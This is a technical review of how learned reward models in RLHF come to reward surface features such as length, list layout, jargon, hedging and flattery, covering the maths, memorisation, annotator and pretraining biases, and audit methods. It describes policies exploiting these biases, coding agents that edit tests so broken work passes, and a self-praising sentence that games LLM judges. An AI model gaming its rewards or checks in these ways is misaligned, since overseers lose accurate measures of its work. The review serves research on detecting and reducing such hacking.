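# Reward hacking through surface linguistic features in learned reward models

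## Reward models, surface features and reward hacking

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like that response. Developers train it on human judgements, then use its scores in place of human ratings to tune a language model, because tuning needs scores for far more text than anyone could read. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces its roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning.

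A reward model's score depends on more than the content of the response. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, report that many reward models favour longer answers (the earliest known of these biases), richer formatting, emojis and lists. They also report that language models tuned against such scores readily exploit these biases, so an answer can score higher without being better. Wang, Donoway and Murfet treat the problem as a litmus test for AI alignment generally, because developers who cannot steer something as trivial as style have little reason to expect that they can steer anything more important.

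### From a human choice to a score

Suppose a user writes that their bicycle chain squeaks and asks what to do. A language model already partly trained to follow instructions produces two answers. Answer A is "Wipe the chain with a dry rag, put one drop of oil on each link, then wipe off the excess." Answer B is "Rinse the chain with water and ride until it dries." An annotator, a person the developer pays to compare responses, picks A. The prompt, the two responses and the label make up a preference pair, with A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one. Training sets hold many such pairs. A recent one that Wang, Donoway and Murfet describe has 26 million, selected from a pool of 40 million.

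The annotator never gives a number, so training has to find scores that would account for the choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.2, the difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) = 1 / (1 + 0.449), or about 0.69. The model in effect predicts that 69 out of 100 annotators would pick A. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

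The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 7.0 and 6.2 would yield the same 69%. A score of 7 therefore has no meaning by itself, and a 7 on one prompt and a 2 on another don't show that the first answer is better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) states formally that comparisons determine the true reward only up to an added amount that can vary freely from prompt to prompt.

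During training, the loss, or penalty, for each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. In the bicycle example the loss is 0.37. If the annotator had picked B, it would have been 1.17. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss over the whole set.

The loss depends on the label but not on the reason for it. The annotator may have chosen A because they knew that water is bad for a chain. But A is also twice as long as B, at twenty words to ten, so a reward model that had learned only to prefer longer responses would rank this pair correctly.

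### Putting the score to work

The simplest use of a trained reward model is best-of-N sampling, which does not change the language model. The language model writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. With N = 16, that answer scores on average at about the 94th percentile of the language model's answers to that prompt.

Reinforcement learning does change it. In this setting researchers call the language model the policy. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm alters the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely, over hundreds or thousands of steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard warning: a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore usually subtract a cost for drifting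 away from the starting point, and the policy maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

over prompts x and its own responses y. The symbol π(y | x) stands for the probability that the policy writes y in answer to x, and π_ref(y | x) for the same probability in a frozen copy of the model from before tuning. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the whole second term is the KL penalty. Its strength is β.

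For example, if the policy has become ten times as likely as the frozen copy to write answer A, the penalty for A is β times the logarithm of 10, or about 2.3β. At β = 0.02, the value that Lamparth and colleagues chose for one of their training runs, the penalty is less than 0.05 points, far smaller than A's lead of 0.8 over B. At β = 1 the penalty is 2.3 points, which exceeds the lead. The effect of β depends on its size relative to the scores, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, even though it doesn't change the ranking of the answers.

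The penalty applies whether the policy moves towards sounder advice about chains or towards more bullet points, so it can slow the exploitation of a bad score but does not separate good changes from bad ones.

A third method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), fits the policy to the preference pairs directly, without a separate scorer.

Many developers score responses with an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to score or compare them, instead of a reward model trained on human choices. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that training then optimizes the policy toward one model's approximation of human values, and that the reward reflects the judge's blind spots and linguistic biases.

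Other scorers are classifiers or hand-built formulas. *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) uses the output of a style classifier as the reward for a model that rewrites text. *LexReward* (2026) scores the style of legal writing in part by how closely its mix of legal terms matches the mix in 1,000 real Chinese court judgments. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) compares twelve measurements of a text, including average sentence length, commas per hundred words and the share of long words, with their values in a human-written text. Each measurement gets full marks if it is within one standard deviation of the human value, and its score then falls linearly until the deviation reaches four. The average of the twelve scores is multiplied by a separate reward for meeting a written rubric. The designers of this formula chose to include surface features, whereas learned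 reward models come to use them without anyone intending it.

### What a surface feature is

Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number describing some interpretable surface attribute of the response, such as its length or how many question marks it contains. Many features depend only on the response, but flattery also depends on the prompt, because whether a response agrees with the user depends on what the user wrote. A feature is a *surface* feature if a writer can change the number without changing the content.

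Answer A above has twenty words and no list, hedges, technical vocabulary or compliments. Each rewrite below gives the same three instructions.

| Feature | Rewritten answer | Change in the number |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Start by taking a dry rag, and use that dry rag to wipe the chain. Once you have wiped the chain, put one drop of oil on each link, and when every link has had its drop of oil, finish by wiping off the excess. | 20 words to 45 |
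| List layout | (1) Wipe the chain with a dry rag. (2) Put one drop of oil on each link. (3) Wipe off the excess. | 0 list items to 3 |
| Hedging | It may help to wipe the chain with a dry rag, perhaps put one drop of oil on each link, then possibly wipe off the excess. | 0 hedges to 3 |
| Jargon | Remove contaminants from the chain with a dry cloth, dispense one drop of lubricant per articulation, then wipe off the excess. | 0 technical terms to 3 |
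| Flattery | What a sharp ear you have! Wipe the chain with a dry rag, put one drop of oil on each link, then wipe off the excess. | 0 compliments to 1 |

Hedging is the least purely superficial of the five features. "May help" lowers the confidence that the answer expresses, and an adviser's confidence can be useful information. In the bicycle example the hedges add nothing useful, because nobody seriously doubts that oil quiets a dry chain. In an answer about an unsettled medical question, the same hedges might be the most important words.

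The original answer and any one of the rewrites form a counterfactual pair, two versions of one response that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, produce such pairs with a language model. Because machine rewrites tend to change other things too, they have the model rewrite the result again to remove the added feature, then compare the two rewrites, so that both versions have been through the same process. To measure features in ordinary training data, they use simple stand-ins, such as the number of tokens (the word fragments a language model processes) for length and a yes-or-no flag for list formatting.

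A feature can correlate with quality without contributing to it. Careful writers may use more semicolons, but adding semicolons to a bad answer does not improve it. Other features do contribute, as numbered steps do for a reader who keeps losing their place. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature *spurious* if the average true quality of a response does not depend on it when the prompt and all other measured features are held fixed, and *structurally relevant* otherwise. This classification holds only for the collection of responses on which it is checked, and it can be reversed on a different collection.

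Lamparth and colleagues' definition also applies to a feature as a whole, which is awkward because the same feature often reflects useful content in some cases and not in others. Twenty extra words, for example, may contain a warning not to oil the brakes, or they may be padding. Lamparth and colleagues accept that their definition may count length as relevant wherever it correlates with quality, whatever mixture of warnings and padding produces the correlation.

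Lists also improve some answers and weaken others. They suit the bicycle chain question, where the steps come in order and each stands by itself. They are less suited to the question of whether a town should close its centre to cars. A good answer might say that shops will lose trade unless the buses improve first, and that the buses will improve only if the closure brings in riders. The argument depends on "unless" and "only if", which writers tend to drop when they break the paragraph into bullets. Bharadwaj and colleagues warn that a bias towards lists can yield formulaic text that fails to convey arguments better suited to prose. A reward model that adds the same bonus for a list in both cases will be roughly right about the bicycle chain but will overrate lists on the town question.

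### What reward hacking is

The reward model's score is a proxy for what developers want, which is answers that help people. The score tends to be higher when annotators would approve of an answer. In reward hacking, the score goes up but the helpfulness it was supposed to measure does not. Wang, Tian and colleagues trace the problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

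Researchers differ over how bad an outcome must be to count as reward hacking. According to *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition in 2022. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward, so a hack in their sense must lower the true reward. Common usage is looser and doesn't require this harm. If the flattering version of answer A scores 2.6 and the plain version 2.0, but both give the cyclist the same instructions, the looser usage already counts this as reward hacking, while the stricter one depends on whether the compliment annoys the cyclist. The looser usage is more practical for surface features, since much of what they do to a text is useless but not harmful.

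None of this requires the policy to plan. If flattering answers score higher on average, reinforcement learning makes them more common, even if nothing inside the policy represents the reward model.

The phrase "reward hacking" also covers some rather different behaviour. In AI agents that write and run code, it often means tampering with the measurement itself, as when an agent whose task is to make a set of tests pass edits the tests and leaves its program broken. It can also mean exploiting a fault in a simulator's code, as when an agent in a simulated world finds a glitch that lets it skip the course. A padded answer is ordinary text that the reward model scores too highly while running exactly as its developers built it, with no tampering or glitch involved.

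*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from environments with loopholes, and observes that the first generally call for changing what earns reward and the second for repairing the environment. Engineers can't remove a reward model's bias toward long answers with a fix like locking a test file. Wang, Tian and colleagues use a finer classification, which runs from amplifying superficial traits such as verbosity, politeness and formatting, through fabricating reasoning and manipulating judges, to rewriting tests and logs.

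*AI Finds A Way* calls its own boundary fuzzy, and LLM judges make it even less clear. Suppose an answer about the bicycle chain ends with the sentence "This response is accurate and meets every criterion." The sentence doesn't change the advice, and a program could easily count such sentences, so it is a surface feature by the definition above. But if it raises the judge's score, it does so by supplying the verdict the judge was supposed to reach, which is close to editing the test.

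## Why training on human preferences teaches superficial patterns

Because the loss does not account for why an answer was chosen, training reinforces every feature that set the winning answers apart, which often included length and layout. The effect grows because wording is easier to measure than substance, reward models can memorise, and both the annotators and the underlying pretrained model have their own biases.

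### How a feature gains weight

Real reward models are large neural networks, but a simpler scorer shows what the loss does to a feature. Suppose the score is a weighted sum, r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y), where φ is a list of numbers describing the response and w is a list of weights. For a preference pair, let Δφ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The difference between the two scores is then w · Δφ, and the loss for the pair is

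L(w) = −log σ(w · Δφ)

The slope of the logistic function σ(t) is σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), so the slope of −log σ(t) is −(1 − σ(t)). The chain rule multiplies this by Δφ. Training moves the weights a small step against the slope, and with a step size of η the update is

w ← w + η · (1 − σ(w · Δφ)) · Δφ

The factor 1 − σ(w · Δφ) is the probability the model assigned to the rejected answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that it approaches zero as the model becomes confident in the annotator's choice. It scales the updates to all the feature weights equally, so their relative sizes depend only on Δφ.

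We can describe each answer in the bicycle example by two numbers, its soundness (1 for A, 0 for B) and its length in tens of words (2 for A, 1 for B). Then Δφ = (1, 1). If both weights start at zero, the model gives each answer a 50% probability, and an update with η = 0.1 raises the weights on soundness and length equally, by 0.05 each.

Training can distinguish soundness from length only through pairs in which the two features differ by different amounts. When the annotator chooses a sound answer that is ten words shorter than the bad one, Δφ = (1, −1), so the soundness weight rises by 0.05 and the length weight falls by 0.05. Suppose the annotator picks the sound answer in ten pairs, and it is ten words longer in eight of them and ten words shorter in the other two. Starting from zero, one combined step over all ten pairs raises the soundness weight to 0.5 and the length weight to 0.3.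 In general, the first step changes each weight in proportion to the average difference in that feature between chosen and rejected responses, so any feature that is more common in chosen responses gains weight, even if it caused none of the choices.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) analyses a linear model of this kind trained with DPO. The paper assumes that choices depend only on certain "core" features, and describes two ways a spurious feature can still gain weight. Chosen responses may have more of it on average, or differences in it may correlate with differences in the core features, so that it also helps predict which response is chosen. Both depend on how the responses and choices are distributed, so collecting more comparisons from the same source doesn't prevent them.

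Further training can remove the weight on length, but only under favourable conditions. If the model measures soundness exactly, and annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with soundness as the only input, the best fit to a large dataset gives length a weight of zero, even when length and soundness are strongly correlated. Real reward models don't meet the first condition, because they can only measure soundness approximately.

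When the model has only one feature to go on, the weight follows directly from how often annotators choose the answer that has it. Take the pairs in which one answer has a list and the other does not, and let p be the share in which the answer with the list won. The average loss is lowest when σ(w) = p, which means

w = log( p / (1 − p) )

Bharadwaj and colleagues report a choice rate of 65.5% for structured answers in human preference data, which gives a weight of log(0.655 / 0.345), or 0.64. Putting B's bad advice into a list would therefore cut A's lead over B from 0.8 to 0.16, and the model's probability for A would drop from 69% to 54%. Even a choice rate of 52.4% gives a weight of 0.10.

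### Form is easier to read than substance

An annotator who knows nothing about bicycle chains can see which of two answers about them is longer, but has to guess which is right from visible features such as length. In psychology, the lens model of judgement describes how people infer a quality they can't observe from cues they can.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, looked for such cues in PRISM, a public dataset in which people from many countries talked to 21 language models and rated the answers from 1 to 100. Their analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers. Before rating any answers, participants scored how much they cared about various qualities. Helpfulness and factuality scored highest, both at nearly 90 on a 100-point scale, but length correlated most strongly with the ratings participants then gave. Among answers to the same prompt, an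 answer one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more points, controlling for eleven other features, the model that wrote it and its position on the screen. The same increase in relevance to the prompt corresponded to 3.69 more points, and in the use of lists and headings to 1.93 more.

People also perceived longer answers as more factual. The density of numbers and names, which the researchers had chosen as a sign of factual content, was almost unrelated to how factual an answer seemed. These are correlations, and longer answers may actually contain more facts, but a reward model trained on the ratings would still get most of its evidence about facts from length. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues use the term "survivor features" for traits, such as verbosity and formatting, that remain when developers reduce a complex judgement to one number.

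A small calculation shows how much weight a useless feature can gain in this way. Statisticians know the problem as errors in variables. Let quality be substance alone, so that length contributes nothing. Put substance and length on scales where each has a variance of 1, and let their correlation be 0.4, since people with more to say tend to write more. The model never sees substance itself. It sees a blurred reading of it, X, which is substance plus random noise, and the noise also has a variance of 1. Length, L, it sees perfectly. Now predict quality as aX + bL by least squares. The best a and b satisfy

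2a + 0.4b = 1

0.4a + b = 0.4

The first equation sets the prediction's covariance with X equal to quality's covariance with X. The 2 is the variance of X, half from substance and half from noise. The second equation does the same for L. Solving them gives a = 0.84 / 1.84, or 0.46, and b = 0.40 / 1.84, or 0.22. Without the noise, a would be 1 and b would be 0.

The weights depend on how blurred the reading is:

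| Variance of the noise | Weight on substance | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.37 |

When substance is measured with noise of variance 1, adding length to the prediction raises the share of variation in quality it explains from 50% to 54%, and a test on fresh data of the same kind would confirm the gain. But the prediction becomes misleading when someone changes length alone. Padding an answer by one standard deviation raises its predicted quality by 0.22 without changing its real quality. Measuring substance more precisely would help, but a larger sample would not, because the two equations already describe an unlimited one. Reward models learn from choices, with a logistic loss instead of least squares, but noise in the important feature still shifts weight to the features correlated with it.

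Annotators are also inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their first answers, and preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. Someone who picks their usual favourite with a probability of 0.8 each time would agree with themselves about that often, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The "slightly better" labels were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones.

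If these slips are random, they shrink every weight by roughly the same proportion and give length no advantage. They favour length if annotators settle close calls by form, and there is some reason to think they do. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that annotators under time pressure may fall back on superficial features, and that when an answer has both strengths and weaknesses, they judge it by whichever aspect stands out. If annotators have no "unsure" option, the dataset records that judgement as a preference like any other. Some disagreement is about form itself. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces disagreement between annotators to vague prompts and refusals, but also to personal taste in whether an answer comes as paragraphs or a list.

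Inconsistent choices can also make a reward model more likely to rely on a spurious feature, even one that no annotator is attending to. *Freeze then Train* (2022) shows theoretically that, roughly, ordinary training is sure to learn the core features well only if the labels follow them more closely than the spurious features follow the labels. Erratic annotators weaken the link between the core features and the labels, which makes this condition harder to meet.

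Even when annotators are perfectly consistent, their comparisons can fail to show which features they prefer. If the sounder answer were also the longer one in every pair, a scorer that used only soundness would rank all the pairs correctly, but so would one that used only length or any mixture of the two. All of these scorers would also do equally well on a test set from the same source. In real datasets the overlap between features is only partial, but there are thousands of features, and many different reward functions fit the same comparisons about equally well.

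### Learning the exceptions by heart

A large network can also lower its loss by memorising particular pairs. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much reward models do this and which pairs they memorise. They drew about 57,900 preference pairs from PRISM, whose responses came from 21 language models. Their other dataset, which they call COMMUNITY, has about 137,000 pairs from 770 English-speaking users in India and the United States. A single model wrote all of its responses.

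For each dataset they drew 25 random subsets and trained a reward model on each, starting every time from the same small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. Each preference pair was in 20 of the subsets and absent from the other 5. They divided the data by user, so that no model could learn a person's preferences from one pair and apply them to a held-out pair from the same person. For every pair they then computed its counterfactual memorisation:

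CM = TM − TG

TM (training memorisation) is the average probability that reward models trained on a pair gave to the user's choice. TG (testing generalisation) is the same average for models that were not trained on the pair. CM is TM minus TG. If TM is 0.95 and TG is 0.40, CM is 0.55, and the models trained on the pair got it right mostly because it was in their training data. If both are 0.95, CM is zero, and a general rule was enough to get the pair right.

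To find out what kinds of pairs the models memorised, Verhoeven and colleagues used software and language models to annotate every response with 84 features, such as sentence count, politeness, emotional tone and whether it complied with the request or flattered the user. They also included the datasets' information about users and models. They then trained a small neural network to predict TM, TG and CM from the differences between chosen and rejected responses, and used Shapley values, a standard attribution method, to divide each prediction among the features. In PRISM, the network explained 56% of the variation in TM, 52% in TG and 39% in CM.

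The models mostly memorised easy pairs. In PRISM, a wide gap between a user's ratings of two answers, such as 95 and 10, went with a high TM but made little difference to TG. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation because a good reward model would handle the obvious cases with general rules and memorise only the difficult ones. Part of the PRISM result may come from the loss they used, which included the size of the rating gap. But the COMMUNITY loss had no such term, and the estimated gap still predicted TM far better than TG. The result is surprising because the update rule above takes the smallest steps on pairs that the model already ranks with confidence. Verhoeven and colleagues leave open how the Bradley–Terry loss contributes to it.

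The strongest predictor of memorisation in PRISM was which language model had written each response. The reward models did not receive this information, so they must have inferred it from the style of the text. Their scores ranked the language models in nearly the same order as the users did. When a user went against that order and preferred a response from an unpopular model, reward models that had not seen the pair tended to get it wrong, while those that had trained on it did much better. Some reliance on style is reasonable, since better language models do write better answers, but a reward model that relies on it will misjudge a good answer written in the style of a weaker model.

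In COMMUNITY, reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. These users' English was no weaker than other users', and they discussed similar topics. Unlike the others, nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's creators ran to bring in less educated people. The reward models weren't given users' education or recruitment wave and could only have inferred them from prompts and choices. Because education and wave overlap almost completely, the study can't separate their effects.

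The reward models learned a general preference for longer responses and memorised the exceptions. When the chosen response was longer or more complex than the rejected one, models that had never seen the pair usually ranked it correctly. When it was shorter, they tended to fail unless they had trained on that pair. A separate analysis of PRISM found that in the most heavily memorised pairs, the chosen response was brief, sometimes a single word. Similarly, the models ranked compliant answers above refusals without having trained on the pair, but had to memorise the cases in which a user preferred a refusal.

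When a reward model learns to favour longer answers and memorises the exceptions, its accuracy on its training data overstates how well it judges answers. It correctly scores the pairs in which the shorter answer won only because it has memorised those pairs. A policy in training writes new text, which the reward model scores using only the general preference for length.

These experiments probably overstate how much reward models in use have memorised. Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained for three passes over the data, although accuracy on held-out pairs had peaked after one (65% in PRISM, against 63% after three). Each TG figure is based on only five models, and the attributions show associations rather than causes. Model size is less of a concern, at least over a small range, because repeating the PRISM experiment with a model three times as large gave very similar results.

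### The annotators' own taste

In the cases so far, reward models favored length as a stand-in for something else. Annotators may also simply like certain kinds of wording. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) asked whether this preference explains why language models overuse words like "delve" and "intricate".

They first compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2. Llama Base was trained only to predict text, while Llama Instruct had further training that included DPO on human preferences. Each version continued the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, writing more than two million words in total. The adjective "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the Base text and 51.4 times per million in the Instruct text. The verb "underscore" went from 4.3 to 124.9. Instruct used 814 words significantly more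 often than Base did, and it used 813 of those more often than the human authors did in the real second halves.

The percentages in this comparison, such as the 8,342% rise for "nuanced", are less reliable than they look, because Base's rate of 0.6 per million is about one occurrence in a text of that size. "Radar" also rose by 2,590%, apparently because several of the abstracts were about radar and only Instruct stayed on topic. Instruct also differs from Base in more than preference tuning, since Meta trained it to follow instructions, use tools and avoid harmful output. Juzek and Ward reply that none of these steps is known to cause word overuse, but one of them still could.

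Juzek and Ward ran an experiment with human raters. They had Llama Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords, discarded those that contained notorious "AI words" such as "realm", and chose 30 pairs from the rest. In each pair, one version had many of the words that Llama Instruct favours and the other had few, but they were nearly the same length (105 and 104 words on average). Juzek and Ward recruited 400 participants and asked each to rate 20 pairs. To resemble the workforce that AI companies often hire for such work, 90% of the participants were in Africa and the rest were in Southeast Asia.

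Of a possible 8,000 ratings, 4,039 remained after exclusions, and in 52.4% of them the participant preferred the version with more of the favoured words. Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant, on the basis of a test that treats every rating as independent. But one person could supply 20 ratings, and each pair received about 135. They also fitted a model that allows for this, and the figures they give for it imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. That puts 52.4% only one and a half standard errors above an even split, which could easily be chance. (The significance level they report for this model is for a comparison with zero, not with 50%.)

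Juzek and Ward excluded 46.8% of the participants, mostly for failing trap questions that told them to click a particular button. They describe this rate as normal for online studies, but it makes the result harder to apply to real annotation, where some people who skim may stay in the data. They suggest that hurried annotators may treat certain words as a sign of quality in unfamiliar text. If so, the careful participants who remained would show the effect at its weakest. But the excluded participants may have been clicking at random.

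The result for "nuanced", the word with the largest rise, fits the hypothesis least well. Participants preferred the word-rich version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", against 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward, who had not planned this comparison, suggest that readers may have begun to notice and dislike the word. The experiment makes it plausible that annotators slightly favour such vocabulary, but does not establish it. A small effect is still consistent with the hypothesis, because optimisation can enlarge even a weight of 0.10.

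There is stronger evidence that annotators like familiar-sounding text in general. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They connect it with findings in psychology that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that they take text which is easy to process to be truer and better. In words, their formula for the reward that training learns is

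learned reward = real usefulness + α · typicality + noise

Typicality here is the logarithm of the probability that a pretrained language model gives to the response. If α, the weight on typicality, is above zero, the more predictable of two equally useful answers scores higher. The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but more predictable answers still received higher helpfulness ratings. α was 0.57 ± 0.07 when one pretrained model measured typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 when another did.

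Equally correct answers are not always equally useful, however. A correct answer can be badly organised, and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that improbable text is often defective, so part of α may reflect a reasonable dislike of clumsy writing. LLM judges have a similar preference. Work reviewed in the same paper attributes their well-known bias towards their own writing largely to a preference for text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. The paper itself finds that training after pretraining barely changes this preference, which suggests that most of it comes from pretraining.

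### What the pretrained model brings

Reward models, too, usually start as pretrained language models. Developers replace the last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number, then train the model on preference pairs. The other layers start this training with their pretrained weights.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Then they compared the ranks of words from two lists that psychologists had compiled, one for agency, or individual achievement ("success", "skills"), and one for communion, or relationships ("love", "friends"). The Llama-based models ranked agency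 words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, as expected if it reflects what the models score as good. In earlier work on two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, the Llama-based one gave its top scores to versions of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based one to versions of "Love".

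The original language models show the same split in the probabilities they give to these words before any instruction tuning, so the leaning predates the preference data. It isn't strictly a surface feature, because in a one-word answer the word is the whole content, and Christian and colleagues did not test length or lists. But when several reward functions fit the comparisons, the starting point helps determine which one training reaches, and that should hold for vocabulary and layout as much as for values.

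More preference data reduces the inheritance slowly. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. In a run on about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two narrowed for roughly the first third of training, then stopped narrowing with a clear difference remaining. In runs on different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to bring the two close together. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, leaned even further towards communion than Gemma's, and 100,000 pairs did not close their gap with either of the others. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preferences. That group's method deliberately preserves the language model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved the leaning too.

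## What current reward models reward besides quality

Anyone who can run a reward model can test what it responds to by having it score texts. The obvious method, grouping many responses by a feature such as length and comparing average scores, shows only a correlation. That is a poor guide to what the model rewards, because features tend to occur together in ordinary text.

### Isolating one feature

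Suppose that hostile film reviews contain more typos than friendly ones, and that a reward model penalises typos but is indifferent to mood. Friendly reviews will still score higher on average, and a larger sample won't change that. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, use this example to argue that the quantity to measure is a causal effect:

effect = average of [ r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) ]

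Here y₁ and y₀ are a perfect counterfactual pair, the same response with and without the feature. In practice, the language model that rewrites the response also changes other things, so real pairs are imperfect.

GPT-4o, the rewriter in these experiments, nearly always corrects typos, whatever its instructions. In one case, it was asked to change a misspelled review only so that it no longer began with a vowel. It also fixed the spelling, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would give a two-point effect for the first letter. When GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, which is surely right.

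This double rewrite is the whole method. For a response that lacks the feature, the estimate is

r(x, add(y)) − r(x, remove(add(y)))

and for a response that already has it, the rewriter removes the feature first and then puts it back. If the feature is worth f points and the rewriter's habitual tidying is worth t, a single rewrite measures f + t. In the double rewrite both versions have had the tidying, so t cancels and f remains.

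The cancellation depends on two assumptions. The rewriter's unrequested changes must be the same, on average, in both directions, and their effect on the score must add to the feature's effect without interacting with it. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because a rewriter will often add facts to lengthen an answer and remove some to shorten it. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, a short sentence on the benefits of exercise becomes a long one that also mentions jogging, cycling, thirty minutes a day and cortisol. Those additions depend on the direction of the rewrite, so they don't cancel, and the measured effect combines length with the added content.

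The double rewrite does well when the true answer is known. Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated the effect of beginning with a vowel on a reward model's score. The true effect should be about zero. As they misspelled more of the words, the plain comparison and the single rewrite both gave a growing penalty for beginning with a vowel, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero.

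On real reward models and ordinary datasets, the plain comparison showed much larger length effects than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. They also examined a reward model designed to fix several biases of an earlier one, including length. It improved less on length than the plain comparison indicated, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

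### Length bias since 2023

Length has been documented for longer than any other surface feature in this literature. Developers had noticed for years that RLHF made language models wordier, but *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) says they mostly dismissed this as a quirk of the reinforcement learning algorithm. Two papers in 2023 traced the wordiness to the reward model instead.

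Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, scored 4,000 responses and found that the score rose strongly with length. To counter this, they trained two scorers to predict the annotators' choices together. The large one was an ordinary reward model. They added random noise to the small one's input, which blurred the meaning of the words but left the length visible. If the small scorer accounts for the choices that length can explain, training pushes the large one less strongly to use length. They discarded the small scorer after training.

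Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on three datasets and found that the correlation between score and length was 0.72 for answers to web questions, 0.67 for dialogue and 0.55 for technical questions. When they balanced the web questions so that length no longer predicted which response was preferred, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, apparently because it had learned little besides length.

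They then replaced the reward model with a formula that measured only how close a response came to a target length. Policies tuned on this formula did about as well against the untuned model as policies tuned on the real reward models:

| Dataset | Win rate with the learned reward model | Win rate with the length formula |
|---|---|---|
| Web questions | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 58% | 59% |
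| Dialogue | 63% | 64% |

Language models simulating human annotators judged these comparisons, and they may have a length bias too. But length alone didn't determine their judgments. On web questions, the longest of eight answers from the untuned model won only 48% of the time, although these answers were longer on average than the length-tuned policy's. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so that the policy had to reach the target length by being more descriptive.

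Developers have since worked on their training data, and scores have improved on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers. In its hard comparisons, the right answer is written more plainly than the wrong one. Wang, Donoway and Murfet list scores for many reward models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, from 2024, got 88.9% of the easy comparisons right but only 42.1% of the hard ones, which is worse than chance. The family described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) includes a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, that scores 97.0% on the easy comparisons and 86.5% on the hard ones. A version trained on more data scores 93.5% on the hard comparisons, but the smallest model in the family scores only 54.8%.

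The generation of the reward models matters when interpreting the two most detailed audits. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four models trained on the older Skywork data, including the one that scored 42.1%. Fein and colleagues' later audit includes three models from the V2 family.

### Comparing reward models with people

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness (touching on many points without saying anything specific about them). For each feature, they used double rewriting to make a counterfactual pair of answers to each of 100 questions. *Skew* is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature. *Miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which the model's preference differs from that of the majority of three human annotators.

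A model can have the same skew as people and still be miscalibrated. If people and the model each prefer the flattering version in half of the pairs, they may prefer it in different pairs. In this scheme, an ideal model has zero miscalibration and the same skew as people, which needn't be 50%.

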